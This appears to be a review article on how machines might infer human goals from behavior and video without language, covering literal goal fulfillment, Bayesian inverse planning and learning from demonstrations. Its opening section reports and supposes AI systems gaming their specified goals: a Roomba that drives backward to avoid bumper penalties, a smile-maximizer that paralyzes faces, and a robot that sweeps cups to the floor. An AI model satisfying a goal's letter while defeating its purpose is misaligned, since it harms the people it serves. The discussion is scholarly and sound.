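# Inferring human goals from observed behavior and video without language

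## The worry about literal fulfillment, and what goal inference would have to supply

Goal inference means working out what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to achieve from what it does. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Anyone who sees a man patting his pockets outside his front door knows that he is looking for his keys. Computer scientists have tried several ways to give machines the same ability. In Bayesian inverse planning, a program treats an action as one step of a plan and computes which goals would make that plan sensible. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses recorded demonstrations to estimate the scoring rule that the demonstrator appears to follow. Newer systems learn from large collections of video, and researchers then test whether the systems have learned to represent anything like an intention.

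Goal inference is useful partly because a robot that can tell what its owner is doing can help without waiting for orders. It also matters for safety, because a capable machine that pursues a goal exactly as someone specified it may destroy the thing the goal was for, and people are bad at writing down everything they care about. Perhaps a machine could learn those things by watching people. In the hard version of this idea, the machine has no text and must learn from behavior and perception alone.

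### Genies and a burning building

The worry is much older than computers. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group post, cites genies and King Midas, and gives the 1947 story *With Folded Hands* as an early version with machines. In a much-discussed modern version, the 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so the owner holds up a photograph of her, lets the pattern-matching software pick out her whole body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the center.

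Forbidding explosions doesn't solve the problem, because she then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The device also has a regret button, and it counts any future in which the owner presses the button as a terrible one. This safeguard fails in a worse way, because a burning beam kills the owner before they can press it.

Yudkowsky argues that people reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee her death, not because they have a stored rule against it. Replacing that foresight with prohibitions would mean judging every possible path in advance, and those judgments depend on her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. The essay therefore concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

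That claim is too strong for weak machines, and Yudkowsky allows for genies without much power or intelligence. A device that can only lift one object at a time has few ways to go wrong. But the list of necessary prohibitions grows with the number of plans a machine can find and carry out, so the problem gets worse as machines become more capable.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) notes that no programming language has a term for "happiness", so programmers who want to give a machine that goal must define it, all the way down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. If the definition doesn't match what they meant, it can lead to what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which a system meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. John Danaher gives the standard example in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and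 Emerging Technologies (IEET). A machine with the goal of making people smile could paralyze their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. On this account, programmers overlook such plans because human biases filter them out before anyone considers them, and a machine may have no such filter.

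Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a small, real case of literal fulfillment. A programmer who wanted a Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backward.

Christof Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, objects that "intention" is too vague a term for Bostrom's definition. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game surprised everyone, including its designers. They did not intend that particular move, but they built the program to find such moves. Wolf-Brenner also does not blame a machine that was given only half of what people expected of it, any more than one would blame a friend for making a ham sandwich for someone who never mentioned being a vegetarian.

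Both points are fair, and they suggest a better test: whether the result defeats the purpose, whether or not anyone foresaw the method. Literal fulfillment then means satisfying a goal exactly as specified while defeating the purpose for which someone gave it. The explosion counts because it rescued nobody, and the ham sandwich counts regardless of who is to blame. Move 37 doesn't count because it helped to win the game.

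### The empty table

Suppose a household robot has the goal "empty table", and the table holds two cups of tea and a half-written letter with a pen lying across it. The robot sweeps everything onto the floor with one movement of its arm. The table is now empty, but the cups are broken and the letter is soaked with tea.

Several words that people use loosely come apart in this small case.

| Term | Meaning | At the table |
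|---|---|---|
| Goal | A state of the world that an agent acts to bring about | Nothing on the tabletop |
| Intention | A goal together with the plan the agent has committed to for reaching it | Clear the table by taking the cups to the sink and the letter to the desk |
| Purpose | The reason someone wants the goal, including what they would not sacrifice for it | Room to serve dinner, with the cups whole and the letter fit to finish |
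| Policy | A rule giving the probability of each action in each state | With a cup in hand: walk to the sink 95% of the time, put the cup back 5% of the time |
| Reward function | A rule that assigns a number to each step of behavior, on the assumption that the agent maximizes the long-run total | Minus 1 for every second, plus 100 once the table is bare |
| Side constraint | A limit that people respect while pursuing a goal, usually without stating it | Don't break the cups; don't ruin other people's papers |

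The notion of intention goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, and *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) restates his scheme in a form that suits machines. An agent has beliefs, which can be written as probabilities over possible states of the world, and desires, which rank or weight possible future states. It forms intentions about how to behave from both, and these lead to actions, which are all an observer can see.

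The reward function in the table shows how literal fulfillment can arise without any malfunction. Suppose sweeping takes 5 seconds, for a total of 100 − 5 = 95, while carrying the cups to the sink and the letter to the desk takes a minute, for a total of 40. A robot that maximizes the total will sweep. Now subtract 100 for each broken cup. The total for sweeping drops to −105, and careful carrying looks best until the robot finds that it can dump the letter in the sink along with the cups. That takes 30 seconds, for a total of 70. The penalty protects the cups as the programmer wanted, but the letter is ruined because the reward function has no term for it.

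### What the models got from text

Around 2023 this worry began to look dated. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, generally did what its users intended rather than what they literally asked for. Barnett concluded that a model that can tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person goes a long way toward specifying what people want, but that getting a system to care about it is a separate problem.

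The improvement likely comes from the training material. People write to achieve things, and their writing is full of wants, reasons and exceptions. Andreas argues that a model that predicts such text well will learn to represent the writer's beliefs and goals, because these help determine what comes next. In a toy demonstration, Andreas generated 10,000 short documents from three kinds of author, those who believed one set of propositions, those who believed another, and those who believed both. Andreas then trained a small network on the documents without author labels. A simple classifier could still identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through a document. Real text is far messier, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the simplified setup.

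Developers now openly rely on this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in ordinary prose the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the document in training. A developer can simply use the word "happiness", even though it is still not a primitive in any programming language.

Robots have also benefited. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem similar to the table example, in which a robot should tidy a desk without taking apart the elaborate Lego sports car on it. GPT-4 generates questions about each object, suggests a camera angle for a close-up, and chooses an action after a second model answers the questions from the photographs. On 308 objects from 70 messy surfaces, this method beat a version without questions or close-ups by an average of 27.7%. But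 the human annotators agreed with one another only 67% of the time about the right way to deal with an object. A tidying robot evidently also needs some knowledge of the particular household, which general common sense can't provide.

More recent work tends to supply that knowledge directly. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot controlled by a language model cleared a desk while its user was away. It threw out an empty juice bottle and left the laptop, the charging power bank and anything whose state was uncertain, but only after loading a set of workspace-cleaning rules. The room-tidying task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026) requires the robot to leave correctly placed objects undisturbed, and a "household memory" specifies which places are correct.

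Language has not fully solved the problem either. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated scenarios in which the request looked simple but the user left out important constraints that a model could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of them. That was in February 2026, and newer models may well do better. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, Gemini and Claude scored 94.1% and 91.2% in English on grasping the user's goal, but 55.9% and 36.8% on supporting their choices with evidence from the site, so grasping a stated request seems to be the easier part. The worry about literal fulfillment may return in full, as *Foom & Doom 2* argues, for future systems whose reward functions programmers write in code.

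### What "without language" can mean

The meaning of "without language" depends on which text is excluded. On the strictest reading, the system has had no text in its training at all. This excludes more systems than it first seems to, because many vision systems learn from images paired with captions, and a system that reuses a component from one of them has indirectly been trained on text.

On a looser reading, "without language" means only that the video clips have no captions or word labels such as "person clears table". The system may still contain a language model trained on other data.

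People also use "without language" to mean that nobody speaks and no writing appears in the footage. This is independent of whether the footage has captions. Unlabeled household video still has a soundtrack on which somebody may shout "not the letter!", and a large enough network could perhaps learn a fair amount of language from soundtracks alone. Silent footage can still have a label on every clip. A method that succeeds under one reading may therefore fail under the others, and the hardest test imposes all three exclusions together.

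The letter is an awkward object under these rules because it is itself a piece of writing. A system that cannot read has only a pen and ink marks that stop partway down a sheet. A good part of the problem is whether the system could learn, from how people treat such sheets, that somebody means to come back to this one.

### Asking without words

A robot without language still needs some way to receive a request. One is code. *HandMeThat* (2023), a benchmark on communication between people and household robots, expresses goals as formulas in first-order logic. One line of "cleaning up after a meal" is ∀x, table(x) ⇒ ¬stained(x), meaning that no table has a stain on it. Further lines cover stains on the floor, dust on the furniture and tableware, and snacks that belong in a bag. No line mentions a letter, so a plan that threw one away could satisfy them all. (Code counts as wordless here because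 a machine can execute it with no idea what a table is to the people who eat at it.)

A goal image, such as a photograph of the bare table, specifies the final state of only what is in the frame. It leaves out the floor where the cups would land but includes the afternoon light, which nobody cares about. A demonstration gives much more information. If the owner clears the table once, the robot sees the cups go to the sink and the letter go to the desk, but it still has to work out whether the letter had to go to the desk or just had to stay dry. If the owner instead points at the table and moves a flat hand sideways through the air, the gesture taken literally is an instruction to do what the robot did.

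In each case the robot needs to have learned most of the purpose beforehand. Without text, it can only have learned it by watching people.

### The argument to test

The hopeful view is that a robot could learn enough in this way to know better than to sweep. It rests on four premises, and all of them have to hold:

1. Behavior carries enough information about purposes.
2. A learner can extract it from perception alone.
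3. What it extracts includes the limits people never state.
4. The system acts on what it has understood.

Inferring purposes from video can fail in two separate ways. The footage may not contain the needed information. If people who clear a table for dinner move exactly like people who clear it because they can't stand clutter, no learner can tell the two purposes apart from footage of the clearing. Or the information may exist, scattered over thousands of hours of domestic life, in a form that no present network picks up from pixels. Quanta Magazine's columnist notes that inverse reinforcement learning has helped machines play video games and robots do backflips, but doubts that it can reach notions like kindness, which depend far more on context.

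Unstated limits are harder still to infer, because people who respect a limit mostly leave no trace of doing so. A thousand evenings on which nobody sweeps the cups to the floor would look the same whether everyone had a firm rule against it or the idea had never occurred to anyone.

More observation would not settle the premise about acting. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the old essay, complaining about readers who took it as a prediction that machines would fail to understand human values. According to the note, the essay is relevant to what goals one would have to instill in a powerful system. Bostrom also accepted that a machine with the goal of making people happy might understand us, in a passage that Danaher quotes for IEET: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal would still be the one in the code. A robot could learn everything there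 is to know about half-written letters and still sweep this one onto the floor if its goal is still to earn 100 points for a bare table.

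## Working back from actions to goals with Bayesian inverse planning

Bayesian inverse planning tests the first of those premises, that behavior carries enough information about a person's goals, under ideal conditions. The program is given an error-free record of every movement, a complete map of the room, and a list of goals that includes the right one. It only has to work out which goal best explains what the person did.

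### A cup, a sink and an armchair

Suppose someone stands in a narrow kitchen with a cup of tea, several steps from a sink on the left and an armchair on the right. The programmer lists these as the two candidate goals and gives each a prior, its probability before the person moves. With no other information, each prior is 0.5.

The programmer then needs a planner to compute what each goal would lead a person to do. The planner calculates Q_g(s,a), the usual notation for the value of taking action a in state s and then following the best route to goal g. If each step has a reward of −1, someone d steps from the sink has a Q of −d for a step toward it. A step away leaves d + 1 steps to go, so its Q is −(d + 2). The two actions therefore always differ in value by 2.

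A planner alone would predict that nobody ever steps the wrong way. People do, so the method also needs a behavioral model, an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The usual one is

P(a|s,g) ∝ exp(β·Q_g(s,a)).

An agent that follows this formula is Boltzmann-rational. It is more likely to choose better actions, and β sets how strongly it favors them. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, so watching the agent reveals nothing about its goal. In the limit as β grows, the agent makes no mistakes, so a single step that is a mistake for a given goal rules that goal out. At β = 1, a person who wants the sink steps toward it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and toward the armchair with probability 0.12.

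Bayes' rule combines these pieces: P(g|actions) ∝ P(actions|g)·P(g). One step to the left is 7.4 times as likely if the person wants the sink as if they want the armchair, so the odds on the sink go from even to 7.4 to 1. A second step to the left multiplies the odds by another 7.4, to about 55 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. At β = 0.25, each step multiplies the odds by only 1.65, because a lower β makes aimless steps more likely.

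| Movements so far | Probability of the sink, β = 1 | Probability of the sink, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One step toward the sink | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Two steps toward the sink | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Two steps toward it, one back | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Two steps toward it, two back | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The prior matters too. If this person takes their tea to the armchair nine evenings out of ten, two steps toward the sink raise the probability that the sink is the goal to only 0.86 at β = 1.

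In the program's calculation, a step back cancels a step forward. Someone who walks two steps toward the sink, stops and turns around has probably changed their mind or forgotten something, and most onlookers would now guess the armchair. The program still gives the sink a probability of 0.88, because it assumes one fixed goal and can explain the turn only as a random misstep.

### Dots in a maze

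*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked locations, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap the dot could use. The experimenters told participants the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the three locations. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

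The researchers compared these ratings with four models. The first assumed a single fixed goal, as in the kitchen. The second allowed the goal to change along the way, and the third allowed a subgoal, such as a stop on the way home. The fourth was a simple rule of thumb that involved no planning and took the goal to be whatever the dot last moved toward. In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants watched complete trips and predicted which route the dot would take from a new starting place. The table shows how closely each model's output correlated with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

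| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did surprisingly well in the first experiment, because most of the animations make it clear where the dot is going without a theory of planning. It fell short on the mazes with a gap in the wall. When the dot went around the wall even though the gap offered a shortcut to B, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where the dot's latest steps fitted both goals equally well. They were evidently considering the route the dot had not taken, which a rule based only on the last movement can't do.

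Allowing goals to change also fixes the odd result in the kitchen example. Suppose the person has a 25% chance of choosing a goal again after each step, the rate that best fitted the first experiment. At β = 1, after two steps toward the sink and one step back, the probability that the sink is the goal is then 0.43 instead of 0.88.

The third experiment is the most relevant to inferring goals. Some dots detoured through the same spot from several starting places, and participants concluded that the dots wanted to pass through it. Participants were surer when the detour was longer and recurred more often. Effort that isn't needed to reach the obvious destination is therefore evidence that the agent also wants something else.

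No single model fit people's judgments best in all three experiments, so someone still has to choose the right kind of goal for each situation. Baker and colleagues suggest that people also make this choice by inference, since the best-fitting model in each experiment also made the animations most probable. The correlations measure agreement with human onlookers, who can all be wrong about the goal, but matching a sensible onlooker's guess is a decent start for a household robot.

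### The truck that was not there

The maze models assume that the agent knows everything about its surroundings, but people often act on incomplete or mistaken beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student on a campus where only two of three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) can park at once. The student can see the Korean truck from the office door but walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

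Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck was not in the scene. A program limited to visible destinations could not reach this conclusion.

To reach it, the model infers beliefs and desires together. For a single action the calculation is

Pr(B,D,P,S|A) ∝ Pr(A|B₁,D) × Pr(B₁|P,B₀) × Pr(P|S) × Pr(B₀,D,S).

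Here S is the actual situation, P is what the agent can see of it, B₀ and B₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after looking (B stands for both), D is how much the agent wants each thing, and A is the action. From right to left, the factors describe the prior probabilities, what the agent can see, how seeing it changes the agent's beliefs, and what a Boltzmann-rational planner with those beliefs and desires would do.

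Across 73 scenarios, the model's output correlated with 16 participants' ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the agent always knows the truth scored 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A version in which walking takes no effort scored 0.75 and 0.10, which makes sense because a detour is only informative if it takes effort. A model based only on motion cues scored 0.62 for desires and 0.77 for beliefs. It nearly matched the full model on beliefs, but it needed ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters.

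In a second experiment, 176 participants could not see the food carts and had to work out from the agent's path which cart stood where. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, and no alternative model's exceeded 0.63. A robot could similarly learn that a cupboard is empty by watching someone open it and walk away.

If the owner of the half-written letter drops it into the recycling with a pile of old bills, a program that ignores beliefs will infer that the owner wanted to get rid of it, while one that allows for false beliefs can account for the possibility that the owner mistook it for a bill.

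### Plans that run out halfway

People also fail because planning is hard. A Boltzmann-rational agent knows the value of every action and occasionally slips, like someone who presses the wrong elevator button. But someone who uses their only key on the nearest door, and then finds two more locked doors behind it, didn't think far enough ahead.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this into the behavioral model. Their simulated agent searches possible futures until it reaches a randomly drawn limit, picks a promising intermediate state, goes there, and only then plans further. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), runs such agents alongside the real one. Each hypothesis is a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out,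 which saves a great deal of computation because it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. It then gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the observation and drops unlikely ones, though it can bring back a goal that it dropped too early.

In a pilot with eight people and ten trajectories, six of which contained mistakes or ended in failure, the correlation with human guesses was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for a Boltzmann-rational baseline. In one trajectory, an agent that needed a second key turned back to fetch it. People and SIPS switched to the right gem, but the baseline still favored the wrong one, for the same reason that the kitchen program gives little weight to a step back.

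The accuracy tests used four kinds of problem. The table shows the share of cases in which the true goal ranked first after one quarter and after three quarters of the trajectory.

| Problem | Goals | SIPS | Baseline | Baseline with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.53, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.92 | 0.42, 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 0.78, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.56 | 0.73, 0.96 |
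| Attacks on servers | 20 | 0.65, 0.87 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.94, 1.00 |

The ordinary baseline scores no better than chance in two rows (0.33 with three goals and 0.05 with twenty) because it never finished its calculations. On the doors and keys problem, SIPS took 0.86 seconds per step and the baseline took 154. The last column shows the baseline's results when it receives the trajectories in advance and can concentrate on the states that matter. Nobody could use it that way in practice, but late in the trajectory it beats SIPS on all four problems. The case for SIPS therefore rests more on speed, good early guesses in three of the four problems, and agreement with people than on final accuracy.

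The trajectories with mistakes also came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, which made the test easier. Three quarters of the way through trajectories from five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases on the doors and keys task and 73% on the word blocks task, a respectable result given that nobody had fitted its planner to those people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines not to treat failure as proof that a person never wanted the goal. Someone who has left a letter unfinished for a week may still badly want to finish it. However, modeling people as bounded planners does not solve the problem of systematic errors, which push people the same wrong way every time.

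### Helping, hindering and a single frame

Movement can reveal social goals too. In a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, three geometric shapes move around, and nearly all viewers see them as characters with desires and morals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to several agents so that a program could infer from movement whether one was helping another.

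Inverse planning can infer whether one agent wants to help or hinder another if the model lets the first agent's reward depend on the second's. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a strong robot and a weak, living cube of cheese in a kitchen, each of which may want to sit on a particular floor tile. The robot also receives ρ times the cheese's reward, where ρ can be −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3. The robot is a helper if ρ is positive and a bully if ρ is negative. The observer's program computes a posterior over ρ and the two favorite tiles, using the same rule as in the kitchen tea example.

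When the researchers simulated a helpful robot, it often looked indifferent, for example because the cheese was already on its tile and needed no help. They then searched for movements that would make an observer infer helpfulness, and in one study viewers were nine times as likely to recognize the relationship correctly. But the same search produced a robot that seems to help for half the film and then traps the cheese against a wall. Someone who acts for an audience can therefore fool an inverse planner that assumes people act only to reach their goals. Kind intentions may also not show in behavior when there is no occasion to act on them.

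In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer goals from a single snapshot, with no observed movement. Their program samples complete journeys that pass through the observed state. It gives short journeys more weight than long ones, because a snapshot could come from any moment of a journey. Earlier work needed over 300,000 samples per goal in a 7 by 7 grid, because it generated journeys without using the observed state and nearly all of them missed it. Chandra and colleagues got comparable results from 10 samples by starting at that state and working both forward to the goal and backward into the past.

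One of their test problems resembles the unfinished letter on the table. An agent is spelling a word with six lettered blocks when something like a fire alarm interrupts it, and the observer has to guess the word from the stacks it left behind. A partly written page is the same sort of evidence, provided the observer has some idea of what a finished page looks like.

### Goals that are not on the list

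All the programs so far choose from a list of goals that somebody wrote. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this restriction. Its 100 participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks and typed guesses about the word it was spelling. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities, depending on the blocks.

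Rather than go through them all, the program in the study looks at what the agent has already achieved and proposes ways to complete it, much as a phone completes a half-typed word. If the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", "pink" is a natural proposal. The program then uses inverse planning to check each proposal against the agent's actions. If the agent puts a "t" on top of the loose "p", the program rules out "pink", because someone spelling that word would need the "p" next and wouldn't cover it. The program also divides each new proposal's weight by the probability of proposing it, so that it doesn't favor words just because they are more likely to be proposed.

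The overlap between the program's guesses and people's was between 0.33 and 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical. This was only slightly higher than the 0.31 from an exact calculation over every possible word and the 0.30 to 0.32 from proposals without inverse planning. The difference was clearer when the obvious completions made no sense as plans, where both people and the full program were considerably more accurate than proposals alone. The program matched people best when it drew only two samples at a time, so people probably don't consider many goals at once either.

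The proposals in this study rely on the frequencies of English words, but they could be made without text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of an onlooker who sees a friend boil a kettle and guesses that the friend is making tea. A program could learn to connect boiling a kettle with making tea from silent footage of kitchens. It would still need to recognize "the water has boiled" as an achievement, and in the block-stacking study the programmers supplied all such achievements.

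### How much the programmer puts in

The main objection to inverse planning is that a person writes the list of goals, the rules by which the world changes, the penalty for each action and the planner. Much of the understanding therefore comes from the programmer, and the program may only do the arithmetic.

Baker and colleagues concede part of this in the maze study. Their models were given the penalty for each movement and the rules of motion, which the participants were not told. They reply that people already have this knowledge, which is fair for a theory of human psychology, but a robot has to be given it or learn it. The participants also saw the three goals marked on the screen. The study therefore shows that people and the model choose among given goals in much the same way, but it does not show how anyone comes up with those goals.

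Hand-written inputs are still normal. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) defines the task as having three parts: a planning problem, a set of possible goals and a sequence of observations. The goals are therefore part of the input. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) combines a Boltzmann formula with a planning domain written in PDDL, a formal language in which a programmer lists the facts that can hold in the world and what each action changes.

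Suppose the person with the tea in the kitchen is going to water a plant just past the sink, but the plant is not on the program's list of goals. The program still gives the sink a probability of 0.98, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals. We can't detect the mistake from the person's movements, because they perfectly fit walking to the sink.

In the example of the table with the cups and the letter, sweeping takes 5 seconds and careful carrying takes 60, yet the owner carries. With a cost of 1 per second and β = 0.1, a person who wanted only a bare table would do that about once in 250 times. If the list of goals also contains "bare table, cups whole, letter dry", the careful carrying is strong evidence for it, just as a long detour was in the maze. Behavior can therefore reveal a purpose that the person never states. But the program can use this evidence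 only if a programmer has already put the richer goal on the list, included wetness among the facts about paper, and included sweeping among the planner's possible actions, which leaves little for the robot to discover.

The objection is weaker against the principle of efficient action, which is a single general assumption that works in mazes the programmer has never seen. The programmer did not have to specify what it means when someone goes around a wall that has a gap in it. The objection does hold for the list of possible goals, which is much more specific, because the model's calculations cannot add a goal that is missing from the list.

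### Learning the parts instead

Some recent systems learn the parts of the model that programmers used to write, in some cases from text. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian structure but uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. This may work well, but it relies on written knowledge that the wordless robot has to do without.

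Other researchers replace the planner with learned policies. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) presents DRACO, which trains a set of policy networks with deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It then compares the observed behavior with these policies to infer the goal. DRACO needs no hand-written domain and works where positions and movements are continuous, as they are for a real arm.

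*GRAIL* (2026) learns from demonstrations instead. It trains one policy for each goal and scores how well each policy explains the observed part of a trajectory, without using a planner. In tests on grid worlds and a simulated robot arm, it often matched or beat DRACO, particularly when only a small part of the behavior was available. Because the policies come from real demonstrations, the system doesn't penalize every departure from an ideal plan. For example, if everybody takes the long way around the kitchen to avoid a sleeping dog, the policy will include the detour.

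Learned policies reduce the programmer's work, but they may lose the ability to account for what a person could have done instead, which was the best argument for inverse planning. The strongest evidence in the maze study came from the dot's failure to use a gap in the wall. A planner can compute how a gap would help the first time one appears, but a policy copied from demonstrations in rooms without gaps won't necessarily handle the gap correctly.

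A learned model of how the world changes could restore some of it. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a network on pairs of video and actions, without language labels, to predict what a scene will look like after a series of actions. An inverse planner could use such a model to estimate Q_g(s,a) by predicting the result of each action and measuring how close it comes to the goal. Li and colleagues use theirs only to plan forward, and it solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks. It still depends on text indirectly, because it makes its predictions in the representation of a model trained on video and language together. The related systems DINO-WM and LeWM take an image as the goal.

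GRAIL still needs a finite set of candidate goals and demonstrations for each of them. A program could perhaps compile its own set from silent footage by recording the states in which people stop what they are doing and walk away. But these states would include unfinished tasks, such as a half-written letter, as well as achieved goals, such as a cleared table.

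## Learning reward functions from demonstrations

An inverse planner chooses among goals that somebody has listed in advance, but methods that learn from demonstrations can work without a list. They start from recordings of a person doing a task. Each recording pairs every state with the action the person took next. Behavioral cloning trains a policy to reproduce those actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to explain the actions by inferring a reward function that would make them worth choosing. The robot then uses that reward function to work out its own actions.

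### Copying the actions

Behavioral cloning is ordinary supervised learning. It trains a network, the policy π, to make the action the person took in each recorded state more probable. Training minimizes −Σ log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a.

Suppose the owner of the table with the cups and the letter clears it on fifty evenings while a robot records. A policy cloned from the recordings picks up a cup, turns left, walks four steps to the sink, and later takes the letter to the desk. It doesn't sweep everything off the table, because the owner never did. It also doesn't maximize anything, so it doesn't search for shortcuts and risk finding a disastrous one. This makes cloning a valuable defense against literal fulfillment.

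The defense depends on the room staying the same. If the owner moves the table to the opposite wall, a policy that links holding a cup with turning left may steer the robot into a bookcase. A reward function that gives points for cups in the sink still applies, because a planner can use it to compute the new route. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists this as an advantage of learning rewards, which remain useful when the new situation contains additional states. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, adds that learned rewards may carry over between robots. This also matters here because a robot with a two-fingered gripper can't closely copy the owner's hands.

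A new object is harder for both methods. If a vase of flowers appears on the table, the cloned policy has no demonstrated action to copy. A learned reward for bare tabletops at least favors moving the vase, but a policy optimizing that reward may put it on the sideboard or upside down in the sink, depending on whether the reward accounts for flowers.

Cloned policies can also go wrong in a room where nothing has changed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. If the owner always held the cup squarely, the recordings never show it tilting. Once it does tilt, the policy's next action is little better than a guess, and a bad guess leads to a state even less like the recordings. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of leaving the owner's path at each step and never returns to it. On average, it spends 15 steps of a 60-step task off the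 path, and 51 steps of a 120-step task.

With a discrete set of actions, this kind of error grows at most with the square of the task's length, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). Real arms move continuously, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the task's length, even when the physical system is stable.

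*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the standard remedy, DAgger (short for data aggregation). The robot runs its cloned policy, the demonstrator supplies the right action for each state the robot reached, and the robot retrains on the enlarged dataset. This works, but the demonstrator has to stand by and supply actions even for difficult states, such as when a cup is already slipping.

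Recent methods need less of the demonstrator's time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* gets exponential improvements from policies that commit to several actions at once and from demonstrations that include deliberate exploration. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) instead lets the policy abstain, which is often the right choice for a robot holding somebody's cup. Its guarantees hold however the environment's dynamics have changed, provided the learner has some unlabeled trajectories from the new setting.

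Cloning remains a strong method. *Physical AI* reports that learning from human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not, and it attributes many failures to gaps in the data. But even a perfect clone of the owner has no separate record of what mattered about each movement. It takes the letter to the desk, but nothing in its training indicates that a different desk would be fine and a wet one would not.

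### From actions to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions would make an observed policy the best one, reversing the usual problem of finding the best policy for a given reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that behave successfully.

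If the reward depends only on the state, then it is the same whichever action comes next, and only the future matters for comparing actions. The condition, which Oh derives in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is therefore

Σ P(s′|s,a\*)·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) for every state s and action a.

Here a\* is the demonstrated action, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the demonstrator collects from s′ onward. If a demonstrator holding a cup walks to the sink, the expected total reward for walking there must be at least as high as for dropping the cup.

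A reward of zero for everything passes this test because it makes no action better than any other, and many less trivial rewards pass too. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, which linear programming can find efficiently. Two of their three algorithms need the demonstrator's complete policy, and the third works from a limited number of recorded trajectories.

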